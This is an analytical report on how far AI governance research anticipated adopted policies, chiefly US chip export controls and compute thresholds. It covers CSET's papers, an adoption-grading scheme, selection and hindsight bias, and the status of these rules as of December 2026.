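# How well has strategy research identified AI governance levers that were later adopted?

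## What counts as identifying a policy lever before it was adopted?

AI governance is the making of laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. For about a decade, a few researchers have tried to predict which of these will matter most as AI systems become more capable. Several of their proposals resemble policies that governments later adopted: export controls on AI chips, rules that apply above a set amount of computing power, screening of synthetic DNA orders, requirements to report AI incidents, and public institutes that test AI models. How much foresight this resemblance shows depends partly on what happened to the forgotten proposals.

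Strategy research is the study of which actions by governments, companies or funders would most improve the outcome of advanced AI. A lever is one specific action, such as requiring a licence to export a chip. A lever's tractability is how likely an actor is to adopt it and carry it out, for a given amount of effort. Funders care about tractability because money spent on a proposal that no government will adopt is mostly wasted.

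### Who proposes levers, and how a proposal becomes policy

The field was tiny when most of the proposals appeared. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. They worked at university centres such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (which closed in 2024), think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and Rethink Priorities, the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), DeepMind and OpenAI. Clarke also listed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, though a commenter pointed out that very few people there were motivated by long-term concerns. People outside the 60 could therefore also have identified a lever early.

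Clarke describes a chain of work that starts with strategy researchers, who choose high-level goals, and tactics researchers, who look for plans to reach them. Policy developers turn a plan into an exact, suitably worded request, advocates decide who should make it, to whom and when, and civil servants or companies carry it out. Later stages also inform earlier ones, for example when a conversation with an official changes the draft. Clarke uses "strategy research" only for the goal-setting stage, while the wider sense defined above covers every stage through to the finished proposal.

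Most strategy research stops short of a finished policy proposal. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* divides the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that maps the actors and their options, and work that prescribes policies. It finds much more organised literature on the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, writes that researchers also hope to find "affordances", which are actions that an actor would happily take but would not think of unaided. If many levers were like that, naming one would be most of the work of getting it adopted. Other strategy writing argues for a general approach. For example, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise against overregulating in the short term and look for measures that reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

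The researchers themselves claimed little foresight at first. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which he no longer endorses, Flynn (2017) argued that most concrete policy work had to wait until the strategic questions were clearer, and he listed strict liability for AI accidents among the open questions. Muehlhauser (2021), a grantmaker, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the field lacked the "strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. A commenter on Clarke's overview doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to adopted policy.

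*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) defines adoption as the point when officials select one idea from among its competitors and formally make it public policy. Ideas reach the agenda before this, and many of them are never adopted. Implementation comes after adoption, and what officials achieve often differs from what they adopted.

A policy window is a short period in which an event or a change of government makes it possible to adopt a proposal. In the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account, a window opens when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal already exists, and the politics favour action, all at the same time. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the opportunity as often fleeting, so a proposal started after the window opens will usually come too late.

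Policy windows make tractability harder to judge. A lever can look hopeless for years and then pass within months, and a researcher who called it hopeless may have been right about every year except the one in which it passed. A crisis does not reliably open a window. Signé cites work by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of such events depends on the policy area, including whether organised groups are ready to use them.

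### Four claims that people run together

People who credit researchers with foreseeing a policy may mean that the researchers named the lever before any government had committed to it, that they predicted it would be tractable, that their research caused its adoption, or that the lever did what its proponents wanted. Each of these can be true while the others are false. For example, researchers can name a hundred levers without ranking any of them, or correctly predict a policy without influencing it.

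Muehlhauser's (2023) well-known list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, includes a licence requirement for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, outside safety testing and mandatory incident reporting. The post, which Lizka (2023) copied in full to a discussion forum two days later, has the caveat "None of these ideas are original to me." Muehlhauser openly borrowed the incident-reporting idea from aviation and data-breach law. The list is therefore evidence that people had named these levers by April 2023, but not of who named them first.

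Muehlhauser noted that some of the 12 options on his list were more politically tractable than others, but he did not say which. The closest he came to a forecast was a footnote explaining that he left out new multilateral agreements because he had not yet seen one he expected to be both feasible and effective. He also warned that any of the 12 might do more harm than good. Because he did not predict that any of them would be adopted, their adoption would not have confirmed a prediction of his.

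Some researchers did write down judgements of tractability. Between mid-2022 and early 2023, Olvera, working with Rethink Priorities, compiled a database of 443 AI policy ideas and rated them for impact and, separately, for feasibility on a five-point scale. A test of foresight needs ratings like these, made in advance and for failures as well as successes. But these ratings are weak evidence, because Olvera defined feasibility as the extent to which a policy can be implemented effectively, not whether a legislature will pass it, and cautioned that most ratings were quick and made without expertise or careful analysis. Access to the full database is also restricted, so outsiders cannot easily compare the ratings with what was later adopted.

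Claims that strategy research named a lever, predicted its adoption or caused its adoption all bear on how well the research picks tractable levers. Whether the lever worked is a separate question, which matters here only where its success or failure affected how long the policy lasted.

### The adoption scale and the same-lever rule

"Adopted" covers everything from a company's pledge to a statute with fines. A scale of five grades keeps these apart.

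| Grade | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Not adopted | No government or company has formally taken up the lever. Hearings, introduced bills and vetoed bills stay at this grade. |
| Voluntary | Companies promise the action, or a government recommends it, and nobody faces a legal penalty for ignoring it. |
| Executive policy | A government directs its own agencies, or attaches conditions to its own money, by a decision that the next administration can withdraw. |
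| Binding law in force | A statute or regulation obliges people outside government to comply, and the duty already applies. |
| Reversed | A government adopted the lever and later repealed or withdrew it. |

Each lever gets a separate grade in each jurisdiction, since it can be binding in the European Union and voluntary in the United States. Passing a law does not raise the grade until the law's duties take effect. If a government adopts a policy and later reverses it, a prediction that it would be adopted still counts as correct, but a prediction that it would last counts as wrong. Anyone reporting a hit rate, the share of proposals on a list that were later adopted, needs to specify which grade counts as a hit, because counting voluntary pledges as well as laws will usually raise the rate.

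A policy counts as the same lever as an earlier proposal if the same kind of actor does the same kind of thing to the same kind of target. The proposal must also have been public before that actor committed to the policy. The exact numbers may differ, so a reporting duty that starts at a higher amount of computing power than the researcher suggested is still the same lever. A call to "oversee AI hardware" does not count, because almost any later policy would fit it. Each part of a proposal is scored separately. Muehlhauser put tracking chips and licensing large clusters of them into a single item, so a law that only required tracking would match half of it.

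Requiring a proposal to be public means that we may date an idea later than when someone first had it. *Advanced AI Governance* omits most unpublished work, which includes a significant share of the important research, and estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many questions. But a private memo that surfaces after the policy was adopted is poor evidence of foresight, and an undated one is no evidence.

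The rule ignores motive, which is contentious. A researcher might propose that the United States restrict exports of advanced AI chips to keep dangerous AI development slow and visible, and the government might then restrict them to hold back a rival's armed forces. Something similar happened in October 2022, when the US government restricted sales of high-end chips and chip-making equipment to China, mainly on the ground of China's military modernisation. Six months later, Muehlhauser wrote that the equipment controls had a different benefit, which was that they help preserve a unified supply chain to which governments could later attach safety measures.

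Under the rule, anyone who publicly proposed restricting exports of advanced chips before a government did so had identified that lever. Muehlhauser's 2023 list doesn't count as identifying it, because the controls already existed and he left them off, partly for that reason. The list does propose export controls on the most capable AI models, but that is a different lever because it targets software.

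When a policy's purpose changes its design, the rule already accounts for the difference through the target. Muehlhauser wanted the model controls to cover exports "to anyone", so a government that blocked sales to one rival would have adopted only part of the proposal. This addresses the fair objection that purpose shapes a policy, and that a chip control aimed at an army is therefore not really the policy the safety researcher wanted.

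Motive does matter to the other claims. A researcher who expected officials to restrict chips because they would come to fear AI accidents predicted the policy but was wrong about the motive, so their next forecast deserves little extra trust. A government with its own military reasons might also have acted if no safety researcher had written about chips, which weakens the case that the research caused the policy. It can also loosen the controls when its view of the rivalry changes, regardless of how the safety risk has changed.

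### Why the successes alone mislead

Suppose a think tank publishes a report with 20 proposals, and five years later governments have adopted five of them. The hit rate is 25%, but the think tank's website lists only the five adopted proposals, each beside the date of the report, so its foresight looks perfect to a visitor.

Whether a 25% adoption rate is good depends on the base rate, the share of comparable proposals that governments adopt in general. If the base rate is 10%, a random list of 20 proposals would average two adoptions and reach five or more only about 4% of the time, so the think tank's five would be some evidence of skill. If the base rate is 25%, a random list would do as well on average and would reach five or more nearly 60% of the time. If it is 40%, a random list would average eight adoptions, and the think tank would have done worse than chance.

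Even the favourable version of this arithmetic is too generous, because it treats the 20 proposals as independent. Proposals about the same technology tend to share a policy window, and one election or accident may lead to the adoption of four of them together, so five adoptions can amount to little more than one correct guess. Researchers can also raise their hit rate by proposing measures that were about to be adopted anyway, so two adoptions from a list of bold proposals may show more foresight than ten from a list of safe ones.

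The length of the list also matters. Even if the base rate of adoption were only 5%, a list of 443 ideas would contain about 22 successes by chance alone, which people could cite afterwards.

Statisticians call the website's error "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example from development research. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that they all repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 across a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, as repression accounted for about 7%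 of the variation in growth and the slope was slightly negative.

Finding what the proposals behind five famous AI policies had in common is not enough to explain why they were adopted. Even if all five were precise and came from well-connected authors, those traits would help explain their adoption only if the proposals that failed were vaguer or had authors with fewer connections.

The error is harder to avoid when cases are not chosen for their outcomes but come from a group where the outcome is unusually common. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. Nobody had picked those countries for their growth rates, but the region grew faster than others. A study confined to proposals about computing power could go wrong in the same way if governments were readier to regulate chips than other parts of AI. *Insights and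 Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the choice of comparison cases is crucial to judging how much bias a study has. For a list of proposals, the natural comparison is everything else on the same list, including the failures.

Hindsight bias is a separate problem that affects even a reader who has the whole list. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, describes it as failing to notice how much learning of an event has changed one's view of the world, so that the event seems to have been more likely than it was. Attempts to repeat the classic 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's record of them, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a success from 2021, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The large 2021 replication makes it reasonable to guard against the bias,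 but not to assume any particular size for it.

Hindsight can lead readers to give too much or too little credit for a prediction. A reader who knows that chip controls were adopted may read them into an old sentence about "managing access to hardware", or may feel that they were always coming and undervalue someone who predicted them when few others did. The concept of policy windows is easy to misuse in this way, because after the event one can say that a window opened for any policy that was adopted and never opened for any that failed. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg (2024), who work with Kingdon's framework themselves, warn colleagues in *Alive and Kicking at 40* against storytelling and confirmation bias, especially in case studies, which make up the vast majority of empirical work on the framework. The best protection is to use a dated text and judge it by what its words committed the author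 to when it was published.

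## How did chip export controls go from think-tank papers to US rules?

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to have a licence to sell China the most advanced chips for training AI models, or the specialised tools it would need to make such chips itself. Several of the White House officials behind the rules had come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers had been writing about chip exports since January 2019. Their papers argued strongly for restricting the tools, but most advised against restricting the chips as broadly as the government did.

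### Why the researchers wanted to restrict chipmaking tools

An export control requires a company to obtain a licence before it ships a listed item to a given country or customer, or for a given use. Before 2018, US policy let firms throughout the chip industry sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for advice on which emerging technologies it should control more tightly. CSET was just opening, with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, replied by letter on 10 January 2019. Matheny (2019) recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. He advised against controls on AI chips for the time being, and against controls on most AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define in law.

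The argument for this is that if capability depends on compute, a country that cannot get the chips will fall behind however much data it has. Buchanan (2019), another researcher in the group, told a Senate committee that computing power was the easily ignored third part of a "triad" with data and algorithms. A year later Buchanan wrote *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* for *Foreign Affairs* (*Al Majalla* republished it), citing OpenAI's estimate that the compute used to train top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

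Very few companies can make those chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies that could make, or planned to make, chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or smaller, the standard of 1999. Only three could reach 5 nanometres, the standard of 2020, and they came from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2% of it. One Dutch firm, ASML, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest transistors. The US, Dutch and Japanese governments, acting together, could therefore decide whether China could build an advanced chip factory.

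Chips looked like a worse target than chipmaking tools, because a customer who can't buy chips may learn to make them. Matheny's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When US export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, China installed its own, and within a year and a half the machine was the fastest in the world. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) used the same example to argue that governments should restrict the tools first, since chip controls on their own would push China into building a chip industry. Three years earlier, Flynn had argued that most concrete policy work in AI should wait.

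A fourth paper, *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), listed "hardware chokepoints" among ten initiatives for the United States and its allies. Tarun Chhabra, a co-author, later led the White House work on chips. The table compares what each document recommended with what the government did.

| Document | Chipmaking tools | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Control them | Do not control them for now |
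| Flynn, February 2020 | Control them strictly, as a high priority | Restrict only particular uses and users until the tool controls are in place |
| Imbrie and colleagues, February 2020 | Coordinate controls with the Netherlands and Japan | Once the tool controls apply, agree terms with Taiwan and South Korea for exporting the best chips |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Refuse licences by default | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use, but not to the military or for state surveillance |
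| Buchanan, August 2020 | Perhaps the most promising option | Worth considering, though it could help China build its own industry |
| Commerce Department rules, October 2022 | Restrict advanced tools | Restrict the most advanced chips for the whole of China |

By the same-lever rule, the papers get credit for the tool controls, but less than it first appears, because some controls already existed. Khan and Flynn acknowledged that the three governments already required licences for lithography machines able to print transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, though officials usually granted them. In 2018 the Trump administration had also pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of one of ASML's most advanced machines to China. The Dutch refused to renew the export licence, which Khan and Flynn called a "commendable start". They proposed going further by refusing licences by default, across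 many more kinds of tool. They estimated that this policy would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%.

The papers deserve much less credit for the chip controls. Buchanan's article comes closest, because it says outright that the United States could cut off China's chip supply with export controls, but it treats this as one option and leans towards controlling chipmaking tools. Imbrie and colleagues wanted allies to agree on "terms", which could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a ban. Khan and Flynn wanted ordinary Chinese businesses to keep buying foreign chips so that they would have no reason to buy from Chinese factories.

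None of these papers predicted that a government would act. Khan and Flynn came closest to judging how tractable the policy was when they claimed that toolmakers would lose little revenue in the long run, because the factories China lost would open elsewhere and need the same machines. If they were right, the toolmakers had less reason to fight the policy.

In April 2020 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published *Countering China's Technonationalism*, which called for a new approach to high-tech exports and used semiconductors as its case study. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* took the opposite view, warning that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China.

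The most official endorsement came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress. Abdelhady, a lawyer writing on export controls, quotes its advice to protect allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". The Commission also wanted the United States to coordinate these controls with its allies. Matheny was a member of the Commission, so its endorsement was hardly independent.

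### How the policy grew inside the White House

Graham Webster interviewed more than ten former US officials and policy experts, some anonymously, for WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025). Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Saif Khan took posts in the Biden White House. One former official recalled that their work to keep advanced tools out of China began as early as the presidential transition. Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had worked on the Commission's final report, joined them.

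Tool controls would stop China from making the best chips, but Chinese AI developers could still buy them from Nvidia, the leading US designer. In the 2020 papers, that dependence was the goal, because it gave democracies leverage. In 2021 some officials in the group thought this was not enough and set out to win support across the administration for cutting off the chips too. So the best-known part of the policy appears to have taken shape after the researchers entered government, even though their published work had mostly argued against it.

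They may have changed their minds as the evidence changed. In a late 2025 interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said the strongest technical signal came in 2020 from a paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves as developers use more compute. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 followed that May, after Flynn's paper had come out. But this can't fully explain the change, because Buchanan discussed GPT-3 at length in his own article and still preferred to restrict the tools.

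The officials had different motives. Some told Webster that they were explicitly thinking of artificial general intelligence, a system better than humans in every intellectual field. Others worried about narrower dangers such as automated hacking and synthetic bioweapons. A further group was not thinking mainly about AI, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used US software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Publicly, the administration said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation and curb human rights abuses that relied on surveillance technology. Buchanan maintains that these aims were reason enough to support the controls, whether or not someone believed in general intelligence.

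Getting the rest of the government to agree was difficult. Nvidia stood to lose an enormous market, and the toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research would lose sales to Chinese factories. The White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at Commerce from spring 2022, told Webster that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about how to constrain China, but not about whether to. Several former officials credited the outcome to Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination.

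The administration also departed from the sequence Flynn had proposed. It announced the chip and tool controls together, three months before Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own toolmakers. During those months the United States took the risk Flynn had warned about, because China could not buy the best chips but could still buy many of the tools for making them.

Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, and that getting the government to act was the cumbersome part. His account is true of the general idea that compute gives the United States leverage, but the papers don't support it for the chip controls. He and Webster's other sources were also recalling a policy they were proud of, several years later, so the papers written at the time are better evidence of what they believed in 2020.

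According to Buchanan, Matheny asked at the time how many similar levers existed, and whether the team could do the same for ten other things. They later did something similar with biology equipment. But Buchanan knows of no other lever of comparable scale, and suspects that a few interventions account for most of the available impact. If so, chip controls are a poor guide to how often strategy research finds a tractable lever.

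### The explanation that leaves AI researchers out

US officials were restricting Chinese technology companies before anyone from CSET joined the White House. In 2019 the Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which stops US suppliers from selling to listed companies without a licence. It later added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. As Webster observes, worries about the Chinese military, human rights and unfair competition were reason enough for these restrictions, even without visions of advanced AI.

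The campaign against Huawei also gave the Biden team its main legal tool. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and the Trump administration used it against Huawei's chip supply in 2020. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, told Webster that everyone expected this novel use to be the last. The government then applied the rule to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and later to China's advanced computing. The chip controls depended on this rule because Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips.

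This history explains the tool controls well. The Dutch machine, the SMIC listing and the existing licence requirements all pointed towards tighter limits on equipment, so some version of the tool controls would probably have come without CSET. The history explains the chip controls less well, because previous measures had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses, whereas the October 2022 rules covered a whole country, including its hospitals and climate scientists. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes the rules as reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy. They also came out the month before ChatGPT, when few people in government were thinking about the compute needed to train language models.

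Most plausibly, the earlier campaign made strong measures against China legally and politically possible, and the officials from CSET steered those measures towards AI chips. That would be a real influence on policy, but it came mostly from the officials themselves, whose papers had proposed something different. It is hard to prove what would have happened without these officials, as it is for every lever.

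### Tighter rules, and one that never took effect

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing a chip for China that was just within the legal limit. The Commerce Department's export control bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 the administration extended the controls to many more chips and tools. It tightened both sets of rules again in December 2024. Buchanan said the team should have used a different technical test from the start, based on a chip's computing performance per unit of area, and acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

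In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion rule, which capped exports of compute to most of the world. Harithas (2025) warned that countries in the rule's middle tier might form a bloc and chart a "Third Way". The rule also required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most powerful unpublished AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

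The Diffusion rule's control on weights only partly matches the model controls on Muehlhauser's 2023 list, because the rule made exceptions for companies from close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. On the adoption scale, this lever was adopted and then reversed before it bound anyone. In 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the AI developer Anthropic, which WIRED described as a way to bring the company to heel, but controls on one company are a different lever from a general rule.

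### Why the Trump administration resumed chip sales

The 2022 controls stayed in place after the change of president, but the government became more willing to license sales. A former official told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that export controls "aren't in vogue". The first case was the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to stay within the rules. The administration banned its sale to China in April 2025. The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump lifted the ban in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person. In August Trump agreed to speed up the licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

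In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would also license the H200 and other advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, who had approved the original policy as Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) attributes the softer approach to China's restrictions on rare earth exports, which frightened Washington into seeking a détente on technology. Before the October 2022 rules, Biden officials had asked whether China might retaliate by cutting off critical minerals.

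A US licence also no longer guaranteed that Nvidia could sell its chips in China. CSET (2025) reported that by September 2025, pressure from Beijing on companies to avoid Nvidia's China-only chips seemed to have become an outright prohibition. CSET could not tell whether this reflected confidence in Chinese chips or was a tactic to obtain better American ones.

People disagree about whether the controls work, and therefore about whether to keep them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese developers to use memory and synthetic data more efficiently. Matheny had a similar worry in 2019, that a country cut off from US chips would find a way to advance without them. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the tool controls, SMIC would probably have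 become a larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel.

The evidence least favourable to the original proposal concerns chipmaking tools. Khan and Flynn expected the Dutch ban on extreme ultraviolet machines to keep Chinese factories at 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC is now developing a 5-nanometre process with older machines, although at a much higher cost than its Taiwanese rival. But Khan and Flynn also wanted governments to refuse licences for older machines, down to those that print 45-nanometre transistors. The US government did less than they asked on tools and more on chips, so the results do not fully test their plan.

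Officials adopted chip export controls partly because they expected powerful AI, so the controls can also lose support when their successors doubt it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the H200 decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, which left little reason to give up the world's largest chip market. Rapid progress in 2026 has undercut that premise.

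### Where the controls stand in December 2026

The policy drifted for most of 2026. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have based licensing on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, according to Fudan University. On 31 May it confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have used a loophole to buy chips through such subsidiaries for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that the loophole had ever existed. Feith testified to Congress in June that the administration still barred Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line, from China, but he criticised the drift in policy and enforcement.

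Then a scandal gave supporters of tighter controls their chance. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after revelations of an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. US investigators had been examining Megaspeed since 2024 in a probe into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Days after the resignation, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on overseas data centres. Chinese companies had been able to use these centres to rent advanced chips they could not import.

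The rule limits how much computing power these data centres may provide remotely to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. According to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*, shipments to US-owned companies in those five countries need no licence if they meet reporting requirements, and the limits on remote computing do not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

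The episode closely fits Kingdon's account of a policy window. The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, citing CNN, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had already been pressing for restrictions while Commerce resisted. Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it the first good-faith attempt to close loopholes in a year and a half. A forecaster could have known about the loophole and the officials who wanted to close it, but could hardly have predicted what prompted the rule.

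The 2022 chip and tool controls count as binding law in force because they require private companies to obtain licences and already apply. The November rule is not yet in force. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that it takes effect after 90 days, which means mid-February 2027. A grade of "binding" also does not show how much the policy can change, since a president who wants to sell China better chips can approve more licences without changing any rule.

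## What happened to the other proposals for governing computing power?

Export controls determine who can buy AI chips. Researchers also proposed ways to govern what people do with the chips once they have them. A government could set rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, make companies report large training runs and large clusters of chips, make cloud providers check their customers, verify where chips are, or have manufacturers build controls into the chips. People often group these proposals as "compute governance", but governments have treated them very differently.

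### Why researchers focused on compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training a frontier model can take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a trained model can copy it. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, only a few firms make the chips and the machines that print them, so a government has few companies to deal with.

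By the time this paper came out in February 2024, the US government had adopted a compute threshold and EU negotiators had agreed on one. The paper lists 12 possible mechanisms, but its 19 authors disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable. It is therefore useful as a list of levers, but it is poor evidence that anyone predicted their adoption.

Earlier work by Tim Hwang and Lennart Heim gets little credit under the same-lever rule, because it mainly argued that compute matters rather than proposing specific actions for particular actors. Sastry and colleagues name Hwang's 2018 paper, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, as among the first to highlight compute's role in governance. Heim's 2021 essays, *Transformative AI and Compute*, developed the case for governing compute.

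The table gives each lever's grade in December 2026.

| Lever | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Reversed federally, binding in California | Binding |
| Reports on large training runs | Reversed federally | Binding |
| Reports on large chip clusters | Reversed | Not adopted |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Not adopted at home, partly binding for overseas data centres with US chips | Not adopted |
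| Verifying where chips are | Voluntary, with a bill close to passing | Not adopted |
| Controls built into chips | Not adopted | Not adopted |

### Thresholds and reporting

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies that were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report its size and location.

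The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Outsiders can estimate whether a model is above or below these thresholds if they know how many parameters it has (the numbers it learns) and how many tokens, or fragments of text, its developer trained it on. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

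Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the US one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, far below both thresholds.

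Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, from March 2023, is one of the earliest clear proposals for rules on large training runs. That July, Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example of a threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Biden's order used the same number three months later. The threshold is a clear match, although they wanted heavier duties above it than the order imposed, possibly including licences.

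The researchers were only months ahead of the government, though. Matheny's letter recommending controls on chipmaking tools dates from January 2019, three years and nine months before the October 2022 rules. By 2023 ChatGPT had made officials eager for proposals, so it took less foresight to see that a threshold might be feasible. The idea of reporting compute is somewhat older. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers voluntarily measure the compute behind a project in detail and report what they learned.

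President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to require the reports regularly but had not finished it. xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, is among the first models thought to have passed the reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so federal reporting ended at about the time that models began to exceed it.

The threshold stayed in use after the order ended. California used 10<sup>26</sup> in SB 53, its law on transparency and incident reporting for frontier models, and the EU's duties have applied since August 2025. The duty to report clusters has no successor in the United States. The closest equivalent elsewhere may be in Malaysia. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote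 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Do efficiency gains make thresholds useless?

As algorithms improve, capabilities that once required compute above a fixed threshold can be reached below it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> by December 2026, below even the EU threshold.

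Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, by training it further on reasoning problems and letting it work for longer before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the US one. The further training added comparatively little. Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk.

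Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold should only be a first filter. Developers can easily estimate compute before training starts, so a threshold is useful for picking out the models that need a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine what their developers have to do.

A law can also adapt. The EU counts compute that a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. But none of these measures covers the compute used when people run the model.

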